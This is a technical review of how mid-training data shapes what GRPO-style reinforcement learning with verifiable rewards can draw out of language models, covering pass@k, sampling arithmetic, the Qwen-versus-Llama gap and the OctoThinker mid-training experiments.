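# How mid-training data shapes what reinforcement learning can draw out of a language model

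## The stages of training and the gap between Llama and Qwen

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it in stages, first on a huge amount of text and then on smaller, more selected amounts. They often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but much the same procedure improves some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Researchers have looked for the cause in the text used in earlier stages, especially in a middle stage called mid-training. They change that text, apply the same reinforcement learning, and measure the difference. Nearly all of their experiments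 use open models with 0.1 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and most test only mathematics.

### From raw text to reward

Pretraining uses most of the text a language model is trained on. Developers run trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position.

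Mid-training keeps this objective and changes the text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical mixture as high-quality general text plus question-and-answer pairs, instructions, mathematics and code. The general text is included to keep the model from losing what it has already learned. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model family, pretrained on about 5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, then gave the 7-billion-parameter version three separate mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each and averaged the results. Each run used about 1% as many tokens as pretraining. These two stages produce a base model, which predicts text and has not been fine-tuned or trained with rewards.

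Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with answers written by people or other models. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The model learns to imitate both the content and the form of the answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers it generates itself, called rollouts, so it needs no example answers to imitate. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a setup in which a checking program replaces the learned reward model of earlier methods. An answer that is verifiably correct earns a fixed reward, and any other earns zero. In mathematics, the check can be as simple as comparing the final number with a stored one. Each answer receives a single score, though it may be thousands of tokens long, and a correct answer can be rewarded only if the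 model already produces it occasionally.

RLVR usually came after SFT until *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied it directly to a base model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. This procedure is now called zero-RL. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checks, second thoughts and changes of approach.

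The boundaries between these stages are less clear than the list suggests, and those of mid-training are the least clear. Tu and colleagues call the concept "theoretically nebulous" and show how differently developers have used the term. For phi-3.5 it meant a phase that added multilingual and very long texts, for Yi-Lightning a transition with controlled shifts in the data, and for OLMo 2 a change of data combined with a falling learning rate. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found no agreed definition, and they trace the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) still describe its use as inconsistent, although they think the different uses have converged in practice.

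Mid-training often coincides with "annealing", which means quickly lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of training. Developers tend to save their best data for that period. The amount of data varies widely between models. According to the survey by Mo and colleagues, the final annealing stage of Llama 3 405B covers 40 million tokens, while the second stage of Qwen3, with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, covers 5 trillion.

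"Continued pretraining" usually means further training on text from one domain. Tu and colleagues distinguish it from mid-training because it ignores the original data proportions and the state of the optimiser. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats it as the limiting case of mid-training, with no general text in the mix, and adds that developers often implement the two similarly. The composition and amount of the text, and the learning rate, matter more than the name for what reinforcement learning can do later.

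### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

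A step starts with a batch of questions. For each one the model samples a group of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A checker scores them, with 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else in the simplest case. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The last part is the update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and let A be the advantage of the answer that contains the token. The optimiser increases the average of

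min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more probable, including any that had nothing to do with its success, and a negative advantage makes them all less probable. The clipping keeps steps small. With ε at 0.2, there is no further benefit in raising a token of a good answer beyond 1.2 times its old probability.

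In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), about 0.242. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, about +3.9, and each of the 15 wrong ones gets about −0.26. With eight right and eight wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as one of the method's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

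If the 16 answers are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

The base model's success rate therefore determines how much it can learn from its attempts. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, a group of 16 will contain at least one correct answer about 97% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this falls to 15%, and at 0.1%, to 1.6%. Two base models trained with the same recipe on the same questions can therefore get very different amounts of usable signal. Experiments are needed to show whether this explains the differences between real models, but it is one way earlier data could matter.

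GRPO's original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer takes a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. This can make answers longer without improving the reasoning. Several later studies use versions without this division.

### Counting successes with pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one attempt. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@16 is therefore also the probability that a GRPO group of 16 answers, sampled with the same settings, contains a correct answer to reward.

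Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way of estimating it. Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy result, so they sampled a larger number n, counted the correct answers c, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 56 of them avoid both correct ones, which gives 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

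The code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100). Researchers can use this difference to study what reinforcement learning has done. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k does not, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which is known as sharpening. If pass@k at large k rises too, the model can now solve problems that it practically never solved before, which is usually called expansion. Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, complicates the comparison because the best setting can depend on k. For one Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

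### The puzzle of early 2025

After *DeepSeek-R1*, many groups tried zero-RL on models small enough for them to train. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) observed that most of the reported successes started from Qwen2.5, a family of base models from the Chinese company Alibaba that were already strong at mathematics and already produced passages of self-correction. Reinforcement learning on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gave only a minimal gain. Wang and colleagues likewise wrote that the successes had been difficult to replicate on Llama. They saw the same difference between Qwen and Llama in their own runs, and cited an earlier comparison on the arithmetic game Countdown.

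Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested a wider range of models, with six from Qwen2.5 and four from other families. They ran GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training set was about 8,000 questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems at five levels). The scores below are average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the RL gain is the score after reinforcement learning minus the score before.

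| Base model | Before | After | RL gain | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | easy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | easy |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | easy |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | hard |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 | medium |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 | hard |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | hard |
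| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 | hard |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 | hard |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | hard |

Every model improved, and Llama-3.1-8B's average gain (11.4 points) was not far behind Qwen2.5-7B's (14.9). But more than half of Llama's gain came from GSM8K, where it rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 samples per problem, Llama stayed at 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.3% to 15.6%. After training, Llama was about level with a Qwen model one-sixteenth its size.

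The comparison is not controlled, though. The models shared most training settings but trained on different questions. Llama, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math used GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, while most of the Qwen models used MATH levels 3 to 5. Zeng and colleagues also gave the weaker models a simpler prompt, because the more elaborate one made their training unstable. For most benchmarks, they scored the base models by always taking the most probable token but sampled at random from the trained models, which probably understates the gains somewhat.

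Zeng and colleagues had reasons to match the difficulty of the questions to the model. When they trained Mistral-7B on the hard questions, it rarely earned a reward. Its answers grew much longer, its accuracy did not improve, and the training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B did worst when trained on the easiest questions. Both results are roughly what we would expect from GRPO's arithmetic when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right. The number of rollouts also mattered. After 100 steps, Mistral-Small-24B scored about 6 points higher with 32 rollouts per question than with eight, and runs with one or four were unstable.

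DeepSeek-Math-7B is the clearest success among the small non-Qwen models. Zeng and colleagues report that its performance more than tripled in 80 iterations, as its answers grew from around 300 to over 1,200 tokens. (The averages in the table give a factor of 2.6, which may be because the base models were scored differently.) So the gap cannot simply be between Qwen and all other models. But DeepSeek-Math's developers had made it by continuing to pretrain a code model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, so its success is weak evidence against the idea that earlier data matters, and perhaps some evidence for it. Mistral-Small-24B is harder to fit into any simple explanation, because it is a general-purpose model and its gain was almost the largest of the ten.

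Mistral-7B's average score more than tripled and its answers became longer, but the added length was not evidence of longer reasoning, as many people at the time assumed. Most models in the study hit the length limit in under 5% of their answers. Mistral-7B hit it often, and when Zeng and colleagues read the output, they found incoherent text in mixed languages. Its improvement on easy problems was real, and about two-thirds of its overall gain came from GSM8K.

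They therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label specific behaviours in the answers. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and listing cases became three to four times as frequent. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B showed such behaviours from the start and changed little. Zeng and colleagues attribute these early behaviours to the synthetic data in Qwen's pretraining, but they did not test this explanation.

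They also report that for Mistral-Small-24B the advantage over the base model persisted at every k up to 128, ranging from 13 to 30 points. By the definitions above, this is expansion, at least up to 128 samples. This result comes from one model and two competitions with only about 70 problems in total, and *DeepSeekMath* had earlier found no such improvement in pass@k for its own model.

Another experiment in *SimpleRL-Zoo* comes closer to isolating the effect of earlier text. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset for different numbers of steps, then ran reinforcement learning with the same settings each time. The model reached an average score of 49.6 without fine-tuning, 44.6 after 20 steps of fine-tuning, 38.9 after 200, 33.5 after 2,000, and 34.0 after 4,000. A modest amount of ordinary text before reinforcement learning lowered the average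 score by up to about 16 points. Because this was supervised fine-tuning on one model, it is weak evidence of what a mid-training mixture would do.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* added mathematical training, similar to mid-training, to Llama-3.2-3B, the model that had gained so little from reinforcement learning. One version was further trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, and another was trained on FineMath and then on mathematical questions and answers. Both versions and the original model then went through reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO that removes the length bias. The two mathematically trained versions did much better than the original, which suggests that at least part of the gap between Llama and Qwen came from data that a developer could add after pretraining.

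## What the claim says and what a fair test requires

Extra mathematical training gave Llama-3.2-3B a better score after reinforcement learning, but that result fits several ideas about what the extra data did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It says that mid-training determines whether a base model responds to reinforcement learning "at all", and that a recipe that worked on Qwen "failed entirely" on Llama. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.4 points from reinforcement learning in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Weaker versions of the claim may be right, but they make different predictions and need different evidence.

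### Three claims about earlier data

The starting-score claim is that earlier data sets a model's score when reinforcement learning begins. The gain claim is that earlier data sets how many points reinforcement learning then adds. The reach claim is that earlier data sets which solutions and behaviours reinforcement learning can produce at all. Each claim can be true without the others, as these invented scores show.

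| Invented model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | RL gain | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Mixture A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Mixture B | 10 | 45 | 35 | 60 |
| Mixture C | 10 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

Mixture A's 20-point lead in final pass@1 was there before reinforcement learning, which added 20 points to both models. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that the mixture had made reinforcement learning work better. Mixture A satisfies the starting-score claim but not the gain claim, and mixture B does the opposite. Mixture C changes neither the starting score nor the gain, but it raises the share of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts from 60% to 80%.

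Whether reinforcement learning did more for mixture A also depends on how we measure the gain. An increase of 20 percentage points removes 22% of the errors of a model that starts at 10% accuracy, and 29% of the errors of one that starts at 30%. By share of errors removed, reinforcement learning did more for mixture A.

In real results, the gain from mid-training can also be separated from the gain from reinforcement learning. Runwal and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 points of average improvement to mid-training and another 8 to 12 to the reinforcement learning after it, so the larger part came before reinforcement learning began. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) took two versions of a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training on software engineering and one without, and gave both the same fine-tuning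 and then 20 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Over those 20 steps, the mid-trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, went from 63.2% to 63.0%, and the other model's went from 61.2% to 60.4%. The mid-trained model stayed ahead, but Singhal and colleagues say that 20 steps and one seed cannot show that mid-training increases what reinforcement learning adds.

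*MidTool* (2026) tested mid-training data for tool use. The base models began reinforcement learning with much lower rewards than the mid-trained models but nearly caught up by the end, so they gained more in the training environment. On three other tool-use benchmarks, however, the mid-trained models finished clearly ahead. Whether the gain claim holds can depend on which test is used.

A higher starting score also does not guarantee a better final one. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), supervised mid-training lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy below its original 35.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 36.6%. The 0.9-point gain over the original model is small enough to be noise. Wang and colleagues report the more important case, in which longer mid-training improved the results of reinforcement learning but often left the base model's ordinary test scores almost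 unchanged.

### The argument from sampling

The case for the gain and reach claims usually rests on a short argument:

1. Reinforcement learning learns only from answers that the model samples.
2. Mid-training changes which answers the model samples.
3. So, with a fixed recipe and budget, mid-training changes what the model learns from reinforcement learning.

The premise about learning nearly describes the algorithm itself. If a model gives a correct answer with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages this number over questions and calls the result response coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that pretraining helps later stages by putting enough probability on good answers, and that cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining success, can be a poor guide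 to whether pretraining has done this.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also provides direct evidence for this premise. It tested four methods on a task that the base model never solved. None of them ever received a reward, including the two that gave credit for intermediate steps and ran for about five times as long as the others. On an easier version, where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time, all four learned the task.

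Mid-training changes a model's token probabilities almost by definition, because it is further next-token training. Whether those changes make correct answers more frequent on later questions matters more, and that depends on the mid-training text.

Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 questions with 16 rollouts each. If a model has a 0.1% success rate on every question, about 1.6% of its groups of 16 rollouts will contain a correct answer, or about two groups per batch. If mid-training raises the success rate to 5%, the share becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, which is about 72 groups per batch. Both models use about the same compute to run, but the mid-trained one gets about 35 times as many useful groups.

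A group also has to contain a failure. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group of G independent rollouts contains both as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides. At a success rate of 95% the batch is back to 72 useful groups, and at 99.9% to two. Mid-training that makes a model very good at the training questions can therefore raise the starting score and shrink the gain.

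The average success rate is not enough to predict the signal, either. If one model solves each question 5% of the time, and another always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 5%. But the first gets 72 useful groups per batch, and the second gets none.

In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of questions on which every rollout failed had a strong negative correlation with relative test performance (r = −0.86). This is only a correlation, and a worse model would fail more questions whatever the reason. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the success rate themselves in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, which makes their experiment more informative. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on one particular film quotation and trained other copies to avoid it, then rewarded the models for producing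 it.

| Model | Quotation before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on it | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on it | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on it | 42.8 | 100.0 |

Every copy trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. The persuasive comparisons are those within a model, where only the fine-tuning differs. But Clay and colleagues raised the success rate by training on the exact target, which a realistic mid-training mixture would not do, and the task was to recite a sentence, not to reason. They also tried a single AIME problem, on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to only 10.2%. Qwen2-7B had started at almost the same rate on the quotation and reached 99.9%, so the initial success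 rate matters but is not the only factor.

### A limit relative to a budget

The sampling argument does not prove that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, though people sometimes read it that way. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so under plain sampling no answer has a probability of exactly zero. Cai and colleagues calculate that even after 256 failed attempts, a success rate of up to about 1.2% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 17% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, so a problem that looks unsolvable on a pass@256 test could still provide rewards during training.

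Success rates also change during training. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the unchanged Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then learned the quotation quickly. Practice on easier questions may also help with harder ones. Runwal and colleagues report that a Granite model gradually began to solve training questions it had failed at the start.

Training can also lower these rates, even when they start out good. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but basic policy-gradient training drives that answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. The case requires rewards between 0 and 1, because with one question and a reward of only 0 or 1, the average reward is the success rate, so one can't rise while the other falls.

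A success may also be luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct answer gets the same large weight whether it came from sound reasoning or a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing succeeds about 0.1% of the time. A model that succeeds at about that rate may learn nothing worthwhile from the two useful groups in a batch of 128.

More computation can make up for a low success rate. At a 5% success rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, a group would need about 820 rollouts, or about 50 times as many, to have the same chance. Using easier questions instead takes less computation.

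Partial credit can help more if it contains information that the model lacks. Clay and colleagues rewarded five intermediate steps of the AIME problem, with a larger language model as judge, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, by contrast, the methods that scored intermediate steps estimated the scores from the model's own attempts to finish the task. Those attempts all failed, so no step earned credit. Partial credit also had limits in Clay and colleagues' experiments, where the copy trained against the correct answer, 117, raised its average reward to about 0.6, the amount they gave for the near miss 118, but never produced 117 in the final test.

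*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) quantifies the dependence on budget for a simplified linear model. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers that must be scored grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. For answers beyond what the base model can reasonably produce, that number may grow exponentially with the length of the answer, unless a reward is available at every step. The limit from the sampling argument therefore depends on the budget of rollouts, questions and reward information. For long answers, the budget needed to get past that limit may still be far out of reach in practice.

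### What a fair test must control

Ideally, an experiment would change only the mid-training data. This is hard because changing the data produces a different model, which may need to be trained or tested differently.

A fair test requires knowing both models' starting scores, and preferably matching them. Two models with the same pass@1 can get very different numbers of useful groups, so it is better to compare pass@16 on the training questions too. Singhal and colleagues kept only the questions that both of their models solved in some attempts and failed in others. This gave both models something to learn from, but it removed any question that only the mid-trained model could solve, where the sampling argument predicts the largest effect.

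A mid-trained model has also had more training, so the natural control is a model that trains on the same number of tokens of different text. Singhal and colleagues did this for one ingredient, records of AI agents using tools. After the same fine-tuning, the base model scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a model with 100 billion extra tokens but no agent records scored 60.5%, and one with the records scored 63.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the records, though Singhal and colleagues made this comparison before any reinforcement learning. Another option is to use the computation for more reinforcement learning instead, as *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) does in one of its comparisons.

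If the mixture contains distilled traces written by a stronger teacher model, the improvement may come from the teacher's skill, and similar text written without the teacher might help little. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) used solutions from the model itself. Its best version reached an average pass@64 of 48.1% after reinforcement learning, compared with 44.2% without the mid-training, so some benefit is possible without a stronger teacher.

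When test problems leak into the training data, a model can recall answers and appear to reason. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by generating arithmetic problems from random graphs and using separate sets for each stage of training. They also keep the reinforcement learning fixed while varying the pretraining data. The tradeoff is less realism, since their models have only 100 million parameters and are trained only on synthetic problems.

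The prompt template and length limit can favour a model because of the form of the text it trained on earlier. A model that has seen many texts in a question-and-answer format has an advantage when the prompt uses that format, and a correct solution that runs past the length limit gets no reward. Wang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for models that had trained on long solutions and 4,096 for the others. This was reasonable, because a shorter limit would have penalised the long solutions, but it means that those comparisons changed the length limit as well as the data.

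Other settings raise the same difficulty, especially when researchers have tuned them on one family of models. The same recipe can suit one model much better than another. Its questions may be too hard for one model, or its learning rate too high, even though both work well for another. Wang and colleagues trained both Qwen and Llama on MATH questions that Zeng and colleagues had prepared for Qwen, whereas *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained Llama on an easier set. This may partly explain why Llama gained so much less in Wang and colleagues' study than in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, although the two Llama models also differed in size.

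Even the number of training steps can decide the result. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) used rewards that came from the models themselves rather than from a check of correctness. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B only by step 200, so a comparison at step 50 could have been between a model that had already collapsed and one that still worked.

It would therefore help to run reinforcement learning on each model twice, once with the shared recipe and once with the best recipe researchers can find for that model. The shared recipe shows how the same procedure affects different models. The tuned recipe gives a better idea of what reinforcement learning could do for each model, which is the kind of evidence the reach claim needs.

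Finally, repeated runs differ by chance. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its reinforcement learning on programming with three seeds (starting values for the random choices in training) and found standard deviations of about half a point or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five seeds on a 3-billion-parameter model. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so they should differ by nearly 3 points before we rule out chance. Many effects in this literature are much larger than that, but some are not. Small test sets add more noise, since one question in a 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 points.

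### What the studies measure

Accuracy usually depends only on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if a program also finds every step correct. Many studies also measure the length of answers, their format (such as code or ordinary prose), and reasoning moves such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Researchers often use another language model to label these moves, so the counts depend partly on which model they use. Also, a passage that looks like a check may not have affected the answer.

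These measures can be steadier than accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds, and the spread in accuracy was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested. That spread invalidated five conclusions the authors had already written down. But the reasoning was in the same language in all three runs, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. These runs used fine-tuning, so the pattern may not hold for reinforcement learning.

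All of these measure the text a model writes when solving problems. If mid-training makes a model write "let me check" more often, it has changed a problem-solving habit, but that change is not evidence about the model's values or goals.

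## Llama mid-trained on mathematics: the OctoThinker experiments

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reported a much smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-3B in March 2025, three months before OctoThinker. Zichen Liu and colleagues used three versions of the model. The first was Meta's original. The second was *FineMath Llama 3B*, which Hugging Face had trained on another 160 billion tokens, 60% of them mathematical web text and the rest general educational text. Liu's team made the third by training the FineMath model for two passes over NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. They joined each question and its answer into continuous text because they suspected that Qwen's developers had done the same.

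Each version then went through reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and prompt template. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Average before RL | Average after RL | RL gain | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 38.0 |
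| FineMath, then questions and answers | 0.1 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 0.6 | 50.0 |

The third version gained 20.6 points and finished above Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 17.1, but the gain is probably inflated. The third version had the most mathematical training yet started near zero, most likely because it had learned to answer bare questions and the template wrapped them in a description of a conversation. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 0.0% with that template and 38.2% with no template. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two templates and with none. The starting scores differed, but with suitable training questions all three setups reached about 40%. Part of an RL gain can therefore come from recovering an ability the model already had but couldn't show with that prompt. The final scores are safer to compare. The FineMath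 version finished 8 points above the original, and the third version finished about 14 points above the original.

Liu and colleagues conclude that mathematical pretraining raises the "ceiling" of reinforcement learning. But they tested only one recipe, which is not enough to establish a ceiling. They also had no version of Llama trained on 160 billion extra tokens of non-mathematical text for comparison, so their result could come from the mathematics or simply from more training.

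### How Llama's training went wrong

Wang and colleagues began OctoThinker by running the same reinforcement learning on unmodified Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and about 8,000 MATH problems from the three hardest levels, a set they call MATH8K. The prompt was just the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer". Answers could run to 4,096 tokens, and there was no penalty for drifting from the original model.

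Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its MATH500 score rose from 38.2% to 66.4%. Llama's MATH500 score rose only from 7.4% to 10.0%, and its GSM8K score fell. Wang and colleagues found that Llama's output typically started with a boxed final answer, with no working, and then repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

The reward may explain why this pattern persisted. If the answer comes first, the text after it probably has no effect on the score, so the model isn't trained to stop. A correct guess would even reinforce the repetition that follows it. GRPO's division by length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues list verl, the software library used for the OctoThinker runs, among those with this length bias. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspected the pretraining data and changed the data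 in their next experiments.

Llama's failure does not seem to depend on the bare prompt. Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate prompt and a version of GRPO without the length bias, and their original Llama also finished at 10.0% on MATH500.

### Two sources of mathematical web text

For most of their comparisons, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens, in about 5,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. They lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ on a cosine schedule. Then they applied the reinforcement learning described above.

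Wang and colleagues first compared three collections of mathematical web pages. FineMath-4plus, from Hugging Face's FineMath, contains about 9.6 billion tokens. MegaMath-Web-Pro, from another open project (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, *MegaMath*, 2025), contains 13 billion. Wang and colleagues built the third, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, which contains 73.8 billion, because the smaller collections did not have enough data for a long training run.

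Before reinforcement learning, all three mid-trained models scored better than the original Llama, with the two MegaMath models slightly ahead of the FineMath one. Reinforcement learning then improved the MegaMath models a great deal and the FineMath model only marginally. The FineMath model also fell into much the same pattern as the original Llama, writing a boxed answer and then repeating the word "Solution" until it reached the length limit.

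This is the best-controlled comparison in the study. The models had the same origin, the same number of extra tokens and the same reinforcement learning, and they started from similar scores, so extra training on mathematics can't explain the difference by itself. The comparison also supports the gain claim, because most of the gap between the models appeared during reinforcement learning.

It is less clear which property of the text mattered. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to data quality, and in their ICML abstract they call FineMath-4plus "lower-quality". But MegaMath-Web-Pro does not appear to have had a stricter filter. Zhou and colleagues selected its pages with the FineMath project's own classifier, which scores pages for educational value. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) gives the minimum scores as 4 for older web snapshots and 3 for recent ones, compared with 4 for FineMath-4plus.

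The processing differed more. Zhou and colleagues started from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and rewrote the pages' code before extracting the text, because ordinary extraction tools often drop equations. After filtering, they prompted a language model to clean up each page and rewrite it as a logically structured, information-dense version of about the same length. *daVinci-LLM* identifies this model as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

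Zhou and colleagues do not count the rewritten text as purely synthetic, because the model that rewrote it mainly removed noise and rearranged what was there. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads 20 billion tokens of this text sees a lot of orderly explanation in the style of a larger assistant, which may have kept it from answering first and repeating itself. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly by mid-training on the same pages with and without the rewriting and then running reinforcement learning on both models.

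Repetition is a less likely explanation. A 20-billion-token run goes through FineMath-4plus about 2.1 times and MegaMath-Web-Pro about 1.5 times. It covers only part of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, yet the models trained on the two MegaMath datasets performed similarly.

The result also conflicts with the earlier study, in which reinforcement learning raised the FineMath model by almost 20 points on MATH500, but the two FineMath models were trained very differently. Hugging Face used eight times as many tokens as Wang and colleagues and drew only 30% of them from FineMath-4plus. Another 30% came from a second mathematical collection, and 40% was general educational text. The prompt and the version of GRPO differed too. FineMath-4plus did little for Llama at 20 billion tokens with one recipe, but it may still be able to prepare a model for reinforcement learning under other conditions.

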